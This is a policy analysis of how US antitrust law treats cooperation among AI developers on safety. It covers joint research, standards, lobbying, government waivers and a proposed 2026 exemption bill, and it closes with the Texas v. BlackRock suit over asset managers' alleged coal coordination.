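Developers that want to do research together can use the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA). Congress passed the act in 1984, as the National Cooperative Research Act, because it feared that antitrust suits were discouraging American companies from pooling their research, and extended the act to joint production in 1993. The NCRPA requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason. Felstead notes that its definition of a joint venture is broad enough to include theoretical analysis, experiments, testing of prototypes and the exchange of research results. A jointly funded laboratory that studies how to detect deception in AI models would probably fit that definition.

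The participants get a second benefit if they notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement. They disclose who they are and what the venture is for, and the government publishes a notice. If a plaintiff later wins a case over conduct the notice covers, the participants pay actual rather than treble damages. For a loss of $1 billion, they would owe $1 billion plus interest and costs, instead of $3 billion. A participant that defeats a frivolous suit can also recover its legal fees.

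The 90-day period lets the companies start work before they file, which helps because AI moves fast. But the protection covers only the work described in the notice, and a loose group of researchers who change their topic every few weeks may never have a written agreement to file. Companies may also not want to announce in a government publication that they are studying a particular danger.

A more serious limit is on what the venture may do. Felstead points out that the NCRPA expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. The act also generally excludes agreements that limit the participants' other research, unless the venture needs such a limit to protect secrets they share with it. Two developers could therefore rely on the act to study whether a training method is dangerous. If they then agreed not to use the method, the act would not cover that agreement, and they could again face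 treble damages under Section 1.

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 extended the NCRPA's protections to bodies that write voluntary standards, provided that their procedures are open, balance the interests involved, and allow appeals. Such a body could specify how to test whether a model will help with a cyberattack, so that anyone could compare different developers' models and customers could demand a minimum score. The rule of reason recognizes this kind of benefit to competition.

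The 2004 act protects the standards organization but not the companies that take part in it, so a developer that helped write an unlawful standard could still owe treble damages. Competitors have sometimes used safety standards to keep rival products off the market. The process is also slow if the organization does it properly. The Frontier Model Forum would have trouble qualifying for the act's protection on its own, because a small group of large developers does not balance the interests of customers, smaller companies and the public.

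Pro-market commentators generally want the agencies to confirm that this work is lawful. The Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, told the agencies that joint research, safety testing, common standards and some information sharing are often good for competition. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) asked the agencies to confirm that they will treat collaborations on safety standards favourably if the collaborations stay open and do not discriminate. PYMNTS's *Competitor Collaborations In the Age of AI* (2026) also includes safety initiatives among the collaborations that can promote competition. None of these statements is a ruling, and the number of people asking for confirmation suggests that the law is favourable but not entirely clear, which is roughly what the Chamber's respondents thought.

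### Asking the government for limits

Competitors may also jointly ask the government to restrict them all, under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which is named after two Supreme Court cases. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt competing trucking companies. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid people to seek legislation together, even if they hope it will damage their competitors. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) applied the same principle to lobbying executive officials.

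This rule gives AI developers a lot of room. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can meet, draft a bill that would force every developer to stop training above a certain scale, and campaign for it together. They can do this whatever their motives, even if they mainly want to save money or hold back smaller rivals. The July 2026 statement by the developers' employees looks like protected petitioning, and so does Amodei's request for a waiver. This may explain why the *Buist* plaintiffs concede that the companies may ask for regulation.

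The companies could not be liable for asking for a waiver, but a judge might still let plaintiffs use the request as evidence of what the companies intended by their private talks. In *Pennington*, the Court left trial judges free to admit evidence of lobbying if it shows the purpose of other conduct that the doctrine does not protect.

The doctrine also does not protect what companies do while they wait for the government to answer. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., who regularly defended poor people accused of crimes, agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees, which it soon did. The lawyers argued that they had been petitioning the government, and many people thought they deserved the money, but the Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) that their boycott was illegal per se. Unlike the railroads, which had asked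 the government to impose a restraint, the lawyers had imposed one themselves to get what they wanted from the government. Developers that jointly stopped training until Congress passed a safety law would be in much the same position.

### Whether information can replace a promise to stop

All of these routes work much better for information, research and standards than for commitments to stop. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure, but that it is also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. Without a pause agreement, developers in a race could all see the same alarming test results and carry on.

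The formula from Askell and colleagues helps show when this objection holds. With the payoffs used earlier, a company did better by cutting corners however much it trusted its rival, so information that only increased trust would not change its choice. But information can also change the payoffs. Suppose shared tests convince a developer that releasing an unsafe model would cost it 1.5 in lawsuits and lost customers, whatever its rival does. Its payoff from cutting corners falls from 4 to 2.5 if its rival is careful, and from 1 to −0.5 if its rival cuts corners too. The right side of the formula becomes 3*p* − 0.5, while the left side is still 3*p*, so at every level of trust the company now does better by being careful, without having promised its rival anything.

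This reply works if the developer would bear enough of the harm. It works less well for a catastrophe that mostly harms other people, or one so large that no company could pay for the damage.

Defenders of existing law can also point out that a developer is free to stop on its own, and Felstead agrees that this raises little concern even if the public is pressing every company to do so. A developer can announce in advance which test results would make it stop, and its competitors can do the same. Difficulty arises when one company's promise depends on another's cooperation. OpenAI's charter, for example, commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. Felstead observes that OpenAI could stop competing unilaterally, but the other project would presumably have to consent to its help, which would create an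 agreement between them.

A statute would solve the problem more completely. If Congress required every developer to stop when its models crossed a specified threshold, Felstead notes, their compliance with that binding mandate would not be a conspiracy. Developers may lobby together for such a statute and jointly develop the tests it would rely on. In June 2026, Felstead saw no sign that Congress would pass one soon. Until it does, a developer that stops alone has no assurance that its competitors will stop too.

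## The case for government permission, and the case against it

A developer unwilling to stop alone can ask the government for permission to stop together with its competitors. Amodei's request for a narrow antitrust waiver came close to this.

No official alone can issue an antitrust waiver, because only Congress can limit the rights of customers and state attorneys general to sue. What people call a waiver is either a promise from one enforcer or a defence based on a statute.

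Anthropic's earlier *Charting a Path to AI Accountability* (2023) asked regulators only for guidance on the safety coordination that current antitrust law already allows. Such guidance explains the law to companies that fear breaking it. A waiver needs a different justification because it lets companies do something the law may forbid, though supporters often argue for the two together.

### How uncertainty can stop lawful cooperation

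In August 2026, Just Security published a detailed argument for government action, much of it about ordinary technical staff. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that probably affects other companies' models too. The quickest remedy is to call a counterpart at a competitor. But the antitrust risk depends on the details of each exchange, so the company's lawyers cannot approve such calls in general. A busy researcher may drop the idea rather than wait for a review, and a start-up with one lawyer has even more reason to do so.

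This caution can make sense even when a warning is almost certainly lawful. Suppose a warning would spare the public $50 million in harm but bring the company that sends it only $1 million in goodwill, and the company's lawyers see a 1 percent chance of a lawsuit costing $300 million. The expected legal cost is $3 million, so the company keeps quiet. If clear guidance cut the chance of a lawsuit to 0.2 percent, the expected cost would fall to $600,000 and the company would send the warning. The figures are invented, but in general the company carries all of the legal risk and gets only a little of the benefit.

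The evidence that antitrust concerns deter cooperation comes mostly from the industry. According to Just Security, employees of leading developers often say off the record that their lawyers' antitrust concerns are a central reason they do not cooperate more. Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to recognize distillation, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". The companies may be comparing warning signs without planning a common response, which could explain the conflicting reports about cooperation against copying. Most of these witnesses work for companies that want protection or for their association, and the Just Security article acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also discourage cooperation.

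The article also argues that companies should be allowed to coordinate limits on the models themselves. OpenAI at first restricted GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos. A restricted release gives defenders time to fix their software and makes the model harder for Chinese developers to copy, but it achieves much less if a competitor sells an equally capable model to anyone who pays. Testing before release has the same problem. A recent executive order asks developers to give the government 30 days with a new model. Several companies might be willing to give 90, but only if the others did too.

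Legal uncertainty is a weaker argument for permitting a joint delay. Just Security describes such a delay as potentially a per se violation, and adds that public safety fares badly as a justification even under the rule of reason. If so, clarifying the law would only confirm that the delay is illegal. The companies would need Congress to change the law, and supporters would have to show that the delay is worth the lost competition.

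### What each form of permission is worth

The government has several instruments to choose from, and they differ most in what they do about lawsuits by private parties and states.

| Instrument | Who grants it | How long it takes | Whom it binds | Private and state antitrust suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Justice Department | Often months | Nobody firmly, since it states the department's present intention | Can go ahead |
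| FTC advisory opinion | The Commission or its staff | Often months | The Commission, until it withdraws its own opinion. Staff opinions do not bind it | Can go ahead |
| New guidelines on competitor collaboration | Justice Department and FTC | No deadline | Neither agency firmly, though judges may find them persuasive | Can go ahead |
| Voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act | The President or an agency acting for him, with the Attorney General's approval | Months | The companies that join | Companies have a defence if they keep to the agreement |
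| Statutory exemption | Congress | Possibly years | Courts and every enforcer | Companies have a defence if they meet the conditions |
| Law ordering developers to stop | Congress | Possibly years | Every developer it covers | Fail, so far as they attack what the law requires |

To get a business review letter, companies describe their plan to the Justice Department, hand over the documents it asks for, and wait to hear whether it intends to challenge the plan. In 2000 the department gave a favourable letter to the Electric Power Research Institute, which wanted energy companies to share information about cybersecurity. The department keeps the right to sue later. Executives can go to prison for criminal antitrust violations, but the department's regulations state that it has never brought a criminal case after clearing a plan that the applicant had fully and truthfully disclosed.

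Just Security objects that these letters and the FTC's advisory opinions often take months, which is too slow for urgent work. The delay partly reflects the agencies' priorities. In March 2020 the two agencies promised to answer requests about pandemic health and safety projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information, and they could make AI developers the same offer. But even a favourable letter would not have prevented *Buist*, because the plaintiffs are private. Getting a letter also requires a definite plan, which Amodei's essay and the replies to it do not provide.

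The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence, offers stronger protection. If officials find that conditions may threaten national defence, Section 708 allows them to bring competitors together to make a voluntary agreement. The companies then have a legal defence against federal and state antitrust claims over what they do under the agreement.

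In return, the companies accept close supervision. A government official chairs their meetings, and someone keeps a full record. The Attorney General must also find that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 for an agreement on medical supplies that took effect in August 2020, about five months after the President declared an emergency over Covid-19.

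The act treats the protection of critical infrastructure as part of national defence, so officials could plausibly sponsor an agreement to protect power grids from AI-enabled hacking. A general slowdown in AI development would be harder to fit into a law that Congress wrote mainly to increase supplies. Section 708 also works only if the administration wants the agreement, and the current one has criticized the companies' request.

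### Guidelines withdrawn and not yet replaced

In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* without replacing them. The guidelines had explained since 2000 how the agencies judged joint ventures and similar projects. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now chair of the FTC, voted against the withdrawal.

Just Security says the withdrawal of the guidelines adds to the uncertainty, but the largest AI developers may have lost little by it. The guidelines, which were not written with AI in mind, had a "safety zone" for collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 percent of each market concerned. That limit would probably have excluded the four *Buist* defendants acting together. The safety zone also excluded agreements that are illegal per se. New guidelines with the same safety zone would reassure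 two start-ups that want to test their models together, but would give little protection to a joint pause by the market leaders.

In 2026 the two agencies asked for public comments on replacing the guidelines. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the Law Reform Institute were among those that wanted the new guidelines to address AI security. By August the agencies had issued no guidance on the subject.

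The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have a precedent in their 2014 joint statement on sharing cyber threat information. A similar statement about flaws in AI models would be short and change no law. The administration might also welcome a statement that covered distillation, since it promised in April 2026 to help companies coordinate against the practice.

The 2014 statement also shows the limits of guidance. Many companies remained unsure after it, and Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act 20 months later. According to Just Security, the act may not have changed the law's boundaries very much, but it made companies far more certain of them.

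### The exemption in the defence bill

Three versions of an AI exemption appeared in Congress within five weeks in 2026. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, drafted the first in June as an addition to the annual defence bill, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The Congressional Record for 13 July contains a similar amendment by Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, to the Senate's defence bill. On 23 July, Latta, Schiff, Banks and Representative George Whitesides, another California Democrat, introduced a separate bill, announced in the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026).

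The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) gives a list of security risks that companies may cooperate to reduce:

- theft, distillation or use of AI by certain foreign adversaries, such as China, in a way that significantly threatens national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
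- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these
- vulnerability to break-ins and copying that create such a risk or benefit one of those adversaries

The bill would exempt two kinds of conduct. Companies could share information and assistance about these risks, much as the 2015 act allows for cyber threats. They could also agree to delay or limit the release, development, training or testing of AI if they first send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need his approval. The bill sets no waiting period, no maximum length for a delay and no expiry date for the exemption.

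Later versions protected joint delays more clearly and with lighter supervision. The June and July amendments covered exchanges of "information or assistance" for coordinating strategies to delay AI, while the later, separate bill also covers companies that "enter into agreements" to do so. Under the House Rules Committee text, companies had to notify both the FTC and the Attorney General, and lost their exemption if either determined that they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. That separate bill gives the FTC no role. The Attorney General can still ask a court to stop a joint delay, but if the companies prove their defence, he must show that the delay is likely to increase security risks overall.

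The sponsors nevertheless described the bill as a "narrowly tailored antitrust safe harbor" in an announcement published by Capitol Releases. The bill's supporters include Google, the advocacy group Encode AI and the Law Reform Institute, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026). The Just Security article's favourable assessment of the bill's safeguards is not independent, because its writers had developed a proposal on the same subject through the Law Reform Institute in 2025, and the institute advised the sponsors' offices.

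Congress has made little visible progress on the separate bill. The House companion, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), had nine sponsors, six of them Republicans, and went to the House Judiciary Committee. The Senate version went to the Senate Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *S. 5105 (119th)*).

The fate of the defence-bill provision is less clear. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on 17 September that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption in the legislation earlier in the year. The headline's "sought" suggests that they did not keep it. The official record of 13 July shows only that the Senate ordered the amendment to lie on the table, which leaves it available for later consideration without adopting it. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress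 to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reported that industry groups were still asking Congress in early November to add other provisions to the defence bill, so senators may have had time to try again. Nothing public confirms that they did.

### What the bill would change in court

The exemption in the U.S. Senate bill is an affirmative defence, so companies would have to raise and prove it after being sued. Suppose three developers notify the Justice Department that they will delay their next models for two months, and a subscriber then sues. The developers would have to show that they more likely than not acted in good faith and solely to reduce a listed risk. The bill allows no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action to serve any other purpose.

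That is a demanding test for companies that profit from a pause. If the subscriber's lawyers found an emailed prediction that the delay would save $200 million in computing costs, a jury might have to decide whether the saving was a motive or only a side effect. Amodei's phrase about slowing down "without sacrificing commercial advantage" would raise a similar question. An honest company could fail the test because it had sensibly estimated how the pause would affect its finances.

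A successful defence would give broader protection than any promise from an agency. The bill takes its definition of antitrust law from the 2015 act, which includes state antitrust laws to the extent that they are consistent with federal law. State consumer protection laws might still apply, so a subscriber who lost the antitrust claim might try to argue that the company had advertised rapid improvement and failed to deliver it.

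The bill also appears to have a gap: it excludes price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and exchanges of price information from the exemption for sharing information, but does not repeat these exclusions for joint delays. Price-fixing would hardly count as delaying a model, but an agreement not to release a model to a certain group of customers could be both a limit on its release and a boycott. The sponsors' summary mentions boycotts without distinguishing between information sharing and joint delays. Congress could close the gap by applying the same exclusions to joint delays.

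Customers might not know that a delay was coordinated, because the Justice Department would have to keep the notice confidential. Confidentiality makes sense because a notice might describe a flaw that attackers could use. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the risk was real, and private suits depend on outsiders learning of the coordination. The department could publish the existence and length of a delay without the technical details, though the bill would have to allow it.

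The bill would probably do little for the *Buist* defendants even if Congress passed it soon, because companies must send the notice before they begin a joint delay, and the alleged pact dates from the summer and September of 2026. For future agreements, the exemption would cover any "non-Federal entity", a term that includes the four defendants, smaller developers and apparently investors.

### The objections to an exemption

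FTC Chair Ferguson doubts that the companies are sincere. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he questioned why they ask for more safety regulation while also seeking exemptions that would let them agree to limits on development. He has some reason to be suspicious, because regulation binds a company whether or not it likes the rules, while an exemption lets companies choose their own limits and drop them when they are no longer profitable. If the companies believe their products are too dangerous to develop at full speed, they could ask for regulation alone.

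But the two requests are compatible. A statute may take years, while a joint delay could begin within weeks, so a worried developer might reasonably want the delay as a stopgap until a statute passes. The developers would be more convincing if they asked for an exemption that ended as soon as Congress regulated the same risk, a provision the July bill lacks.

Republicans in Congress are divided. *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026) reports that two Senate Republicans commented on the idea on 15 September, and the title suggests a hostile reception. But Banks and six House Republicans sponsored the July bill. Banks presented it as a way to defend American companies against China, saying, "The AI race is one that America can't afford to lose."

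That argument supports cooperation against theft and copying. It is harder to use for permission to slow down, which a senator worried about China would normally oppose. Supporters can answer that a coordinated restricted release keeps new capabilities out of Chinese hands for longer and so protects the American lead. That answer does not apply to a pause in training, because Chinese developers would keep working during it.

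The administration has accused AI companies of "moat-digging", business slang for building barriers against competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 reports that the companies have approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. If that is accurate, the industry has lobbied for more than the narrow waiver Amodei requested in his essay.

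Part of the reply to the charge that cooperation protects the leading companies from competition is that a slowdown restrains those companies and gives others time to catch up. Just Security adds that the July bill would also protect small developers, which now have fewer ways to cooperate than members of the Frontier Model Forum. The charge is more persuasive against restricted releases, which raise Singh's concern about the companies that Glasswing leaves out. An exemption could reduce this danger by requiring open criteria for access, or by having the government choose the partners.

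Hanley and Rao's proposal to structure safety talks better, instead of granting an exemption, is attractive for technical discussions. Trade associations have long protected their meetings with written agendas, a lawyer in the room and careful minutes, and AI developers could add an independent chair or invite government observers. A company that followed such rules would have good evidence that its engineers discussed flaws and tests, not release dates.

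But no procedure makes an unlawful agreement lawful. If companies agreed in a well-run meeting to stop training for six months, the minutes would help plaintiffs prove the agreement. Better-structured talks can therefore replace an exemption for sharing information, but not one for a coordinated pause. People who think developers should never agree privately to a pause will see this limit as an advantage.

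A more general objection is that exemptions tend to stay in force after the reasons for them have gone. The Antitrust Modernization Commission, which Congress created to review the antitrust laws, advised in 2007 that lawmakers should grant exemptions rarely, draw them as narrowly as possible and set an end date. The July bill has no end date. Its sponsors could easily add one, but the protection might then lapse, as the 2015 cybersecurity act did twice. An end date several years away, with a required review before it, would be a reasonable compromise.

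Many of these objections are reasons to prefer a law that orders developers to stop, since it would bind all of them and let none choose its own terms. Such a law does not seem close to passing. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators' bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled by the end of September, and that it was unclear whether they could even introduce a bill before the November election.

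Politico published Anthropic's draft of a federal AI law on 16 October. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that the reaction put the company on the defensive. The draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026). It is unclear whether the draft also contains an antitrust clause. Companies would not need one to comply with an order blocking a model, since obeying a binding order is not a conspiracy. But the slowdown that Amodei proposed was meant to begin long before a catastrophe was imminent, when the government could not yet issue such an order.

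The executive branch can sometimes act faster. In 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days, according to Just Security. But export controls mainly restrict foreign access to a technology, and do not give officials a general power to stop American companies from training new models in the United States.

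## The states' case against the large asset managers, and the defence

Shareholders can also coordinate a slowdown by pressing competing companies for the same restraint. The main American case testing whether this is legal is *Texas v. BlackRock*. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, three of the world's four largest asset managers, alleging that they used their shares in competing coal companies to make coal scarcer and more expensive.

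No court has decided whether the asset managers did what the states allege. On 1 August 2025, Judge Jeremy Kernodle of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas let most of the case continue (*Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss*, 2025). On a motion to dismiss, a judge must assume the alleged facts are true and asks only whether they plausibly describe a violation, so the states still have to prove their allegations.

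### What the states allege

The 13 states then in the case amended their complaint in January 2025. It concerns nine publicly traded coal producers: Arch, Peabody, Consol, Hallador, Warrior Met Coal, Alpha Metallurgical, Vistra, Black Hills and NACCO. Each manager owned shares in all nine. The managers' combined holdings ranged from 24.94 to 34.19 percent in seven of the companies, and were 10.85 and 8.30 percent in the other two. Their largest combined stake was in Arch, and they held 30.4 percent of Peabody, according to Rives (2024).

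The states say that the managers first made public commitments through two investor alliances. Members of the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative pledged to vote their shares and deal with companies in line with an ambition of net zero emissions by 2050 across all the assets they managed. Climate Action 100+ organizes investors to press large emitters to cut their emissions, and one of its documents states that on the way to net zero "coal production declines towards zero". The managers then allegedly repeated these aims in public and pursued them in their dealings with the coal companies.

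| Manager | Net Zero Asset Managers | Climate Action 100+ | Alleged pressure on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackRock | Joined in 2021, on the same day as Vanguard | Joined in 2020 | Asked companies for emissions targets, and opposed or withheld votes from several coal company directors |
| Vanguard | Joined in 2021, on the same day as BlackRock | Did not join | Met executives of at least four of the coal companies, and announced that it would oppose some directors over climate disclosure |
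| State Street | Joined a few weeks after the other two | Joined in 2020 | Gave companies environmental and social scores, and opposed or withheld votes from several coal company directors |

Most of the asset managers' explicit requests were for disclosure and emissions targets. BlackRock, for example, said it voted against directors because a company lacked adequate climate risk disclosures. The states reply that a coal company's only realistic way to cut its emissions is to mine less coal. The closest thing in their evidence to a demand for lower output is Vanguard's 2021 statement that meeting the goals of the Paris climate agreement would require companies to produce less thermal coal, the kind that power plants burn. At a hearing in June 2025, the judge wondered whether pressure for more detailed disclosures was enough to support the lawsuit, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken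 Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*.

The states claim that the pressure worked. Between 2019 and 2022 the average price of thermal coal rose by 25.5 percent, while the companies in the case that mined it cut their output by 19.2 percent. A company that matched both averages would have had slightly higher revenue (1.255 × 0.808 = 1.014). The states also describe a separate market for coal from the South Powder River Basin in Wyoming. The price there rose by 21.2 percent and the companies' output fell by 18.2 percent, but privately held competitors, in which the managers had no shares to vote, mined 6.1 percent more.

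Some of the coal companies' profits rose sharply as their production fell. Hallador's production fell by 1.7 million tons while its profits rose by 237 percent, according to figures from the complaint reported in Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Sues Huge Investors For Pushing “Climate Activist Agenda” To Kill Coal* (2024). Warrior's production fell by 2 million tons while its profits rose by 109 percent, but Warrior is a poor example because it mines coal for steelmaking, which belongs to neither of the markets in the case.

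### An agreement among investors

The states rely on two federal statutes. Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, they allege that the three managers agreed with one another to press the coal companies for lower output. The managers compete to manage money, but they do not sell coal.

The judge wrote that an agreement among the coal companies to produce less would be illegal per se. But courts apply the per se rule only to restraints they know well, and the states did not dispute that an agreement among investors to make companies in another industry produce less was the first of its kind. He therefore applied the rule of reason, under which the states must show that the investors' pressure harmed competition in the coal markets. At this early stage, the states only had to allege higher prices and lower output.

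A second claim under Section 1 is that the managers agreed to press coal companies to disclose their future production plans and the emissions their coal would produce when customers burned it. Competitors could use the emissions figure to work out the tonnage. If burning a ton of coal releases about two tons of carbon dioxide, a company that forecasts 40 million tons of emissions expects to sell about 20 million tons of coal. Climate disclosures normally help investors judge a company's prospects, but these could also have shown each coal company that its competitors were not planning to expand.

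### Shares as a means of reducing competition

The other statute, Section 7 of the Clayton Act, covers the use of shares as well as their acquisition. It requires no agreement and applies to minority stakes. In *United States v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours* (1957), the Supreme Court found that du Pont had violated it with a 23 percent stake in General Motors, which du Pont used to win the carmaker's orders for paints and fabrics. A stake that was harmless when bought can become unlawful later, because the Court has read "acquisition" to include continuing to hold the shares.

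The US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas found the claim plausible because the managers held enough shares to influence the coal companies, they had allegedly used those shares in a way likely to reduce output, and output had fallen while prices rose. The court knew of no earlier ruling on whether investors can violate Section 7 through large stakes in several competing companies, but it saw nothing in the section's wording to rule this out.

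The comparison with du Pont is weaker than it looks because du Pont was a single shareholder, whereas the three managers exceed 23 percent only if the court adds their shares together. On average, each held about 8 to 11 percent of the seven companies in which their stakes were largest. Adding the stakes together makes sense if the managers acted together, so the Section 7 claim may depend more on proof of coordination than the statute's wording suggests. If the states can't prove coordination, they will have to show that one manager's stake of about a tenth of a company's shares was enough to change how much coal the company mined.

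### How an investor loses the exemption

The managers argued that they were passive investors and that the solely-for-investment exemption protected them. But the exemption also requires that investors not use their shares "by voting or otherwise" to lessen competition substantially, or try to. The judge did not need to decide why the managers had bought their shares, because the states had plausibly alleged that the managers used them to reduce coal output, which would be enough to lose the exemption.

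The managers argued for a narrower meaning of "using", under which an investor would lose the exemption only by doing something drastic, such as demanding board seats or threatening to buy enough shares to install its own directors. They warned that any other reading would "gut" the exemption, because every large fund manager votes its shares and talks to companies. The judge answered that the words "or otherwise" cover any use of shares with the forbidden aim or effect. He added that a manager who votes for better governance keeps the exemption as long as competition does not suffer.

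This interpretation makes the exemption narrower than its name implies. A plaintiff who proves that an investor used its votes to substantially lessen competition has, with the same evidence, proved that the exemption does not apply. The exemption still protects an investor from a complaint that merely owning shares in competitors weakens the competition between them. *Institutional Investors Beware* (2025), a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, warned that the antitrust risk arises when investors own stakes in competing companies and promote policies such as lower emissions through votes or direct advocacy.

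The Justice Department and the FTC supported the states by filing a statement of interest on 22 May 2025, which lets the federal government give its view in a case to which it is not a party. According to Gibson Dunn's *Texas Antitrust 2025 Year-End Update*, the statement focused on arguing that Section 1 applies fully to coordinated restraints with environmental or social aims. Berman Tabacco's *Federal Judge Allows Multi-State Antitrust Action To Proceed Against BlackRock* (2025) says the filing was the first time federal antitrust authorities had formally raised concerns about common ownership.

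The agencies objected to investors discouraging competition among the companies they own, to the harm of customers. They did not argue that ordinary stewardship, the voting and discussion through which fund managers oversee companies, is illegal, and they accepted that an asset manager may discuss best practice in governance and oversight with directors. The judge quoted this distinction with approval and decided that the alleged campaign was the kind of conduct the agencies objected to. The distinction will be harder to apply when a manager asks for something that improves oversight and also happens to reduce output.

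### A close call

The judge found no direct evidence of an agreement, such as a recording of the managers planning their votes together or an employee's admission that they had. The states pointed to the managers' membership of the two alliances, but he held that signing a climate pledge commits a company to the public and not necessarily to the other signatories. The states themselves accepted that many signatories had taken no part in any conspiracy.

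He nevertheless thought that the circumstances plausibly suggested an agreement. The managers had joined an alliance at almost the same time, made similar statements and put similar pressure on the same companies. Similar behaviour alone is not enough, so he also relied on three facts that made independent action less likely. The managers shared a moral motive to limit climate change, they had billions of dollars invested in companies that profited from scarce coal, and they had allegedly agreed to seek information about future output. He called the result "a close call".

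The managers pointed out that their votes on individual directors differed, that they had mostly joined and left the alliances at different times, and that they had publicly said they would continue to act independently in their clients' interests. Vanguard added that it had not joined Climate Action 100+ and that the states did not accuse it of voting against any of the coal companies' directors. The judge replied that members of a conspiracy need not all do the same things or act at the same time. He deferred the question of what the managers had actually committed to.

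The moral motive is the weakest of the three facts, because thousands of investors believe climate change is dangerous, and people who share a belief often act alike without agreeing to. The judge's better point was that each manager had more reason to press for lower output if the other two did the same, since a coal company can ignore one shareholder with a tenth of its shares more easily than three who together hold a third. That gives the managers a reason to agree, but it doesn't show that they did. Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025) emphasized that the judge also did not find that they had conspired within the alliances.

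Eighteen of the complaint's 21 counts survived, including all the federal antitrust claims and the matching claims under nine states' antitrust laws. The judge dismissed one count under a Louisiana consumer protection law and two under a Nebraska law, because those laws do not cover the sale of securities. He kept four other consumer protection counts, in which Texas, Montana, Iowa and Nebraska accuse BlackRock of telling investors that certain funds did not follow an environmental or social strategy while using the shares those funds held to pursue one.

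### Why an index fund would want less coal

BlackRock called the case "an absurd theory that coal companies conspired with their shareholders", according to ThinkAdvisor's *BlackRock, State Street, Vanguard Must Face Antitrust Suit* (2025). The managers' lawyers told the court that their clients had not tried to influence the coal companies, as Bloomberg Law's *BlackRock, Vanguard Fight High-Stakes Texas Collusion Case* (2025) reported. That is hard to reconcile with the managers' votes against the companies' directors, unless the managers wanted only better disclosure.

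The financial motive is also doubtful. Rives noted that coal makes up a relatively small part of the managers' portfolios. The profits on the shares also go to the people who invest in the funds, not to the managers. If scarcer coal added $1 billion to the value of the coal shares in a manager's funds, a yearly fee of 0.1 percent would earn the manager an extra $1 million a year. The same funds probably hold shares in electricity companies that burn coal and manufacturers that use a lot of power, and those shares may lose value when coal becomes more expensive.

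The two motives the states allege would also lead to different conduct. Investors who wanted to profit from a coal cartel would have the companies cut output until profits peaked, and then stop. Investors committed to net zero would want output to keep falling, which would eventually make their own coal shares worthless. The states can reply that both groups would want output cuts at first, and that the complaint covers only three years. The states also do not have to choose between the motives, because a moral purpose is no defence if the agreement and the harm are real.

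### Other causes of scarce and expensive coal

The managers have a simpler defence on causation. BlackRock told the court in September 2025 that coal production had fallen because demand from power plants had been falling for years. Natural gas was cheap, and investment in renewable energy was growing. If these trends alone had reduced output by 5 percent a year, the companies would have mined about 14 percent less coal in 2022 than in 2019, which is most of the fall that the states blame on the managers.

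However, falling demand does not explain the prices, because it usually lowers both output and price, whereas a cartel lowers output and raises the price. The judge made this point against the managers, who had not explained why the companies did not mine more when coal became so valuable.

A supply problem could reduce output and raise prices just as a cartel would. Railways could not find enough workers in 2021, and what people in the industry called a "meltdown" in rail service left coal producers struggling to make deliveries. Powder River Basin coal, which had sold for $8.50 to $10 a ton for years, rose above $26 in early November 2021 (S&P Global, 2025). A mine that cannot get trains has little reason to dig more coal, whatever the price. S&P Global's *Complex market factors glossed over in 11-state suit against coal investors* (2025) concluded that broader economic and logistical forces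 seemed to have held production back.

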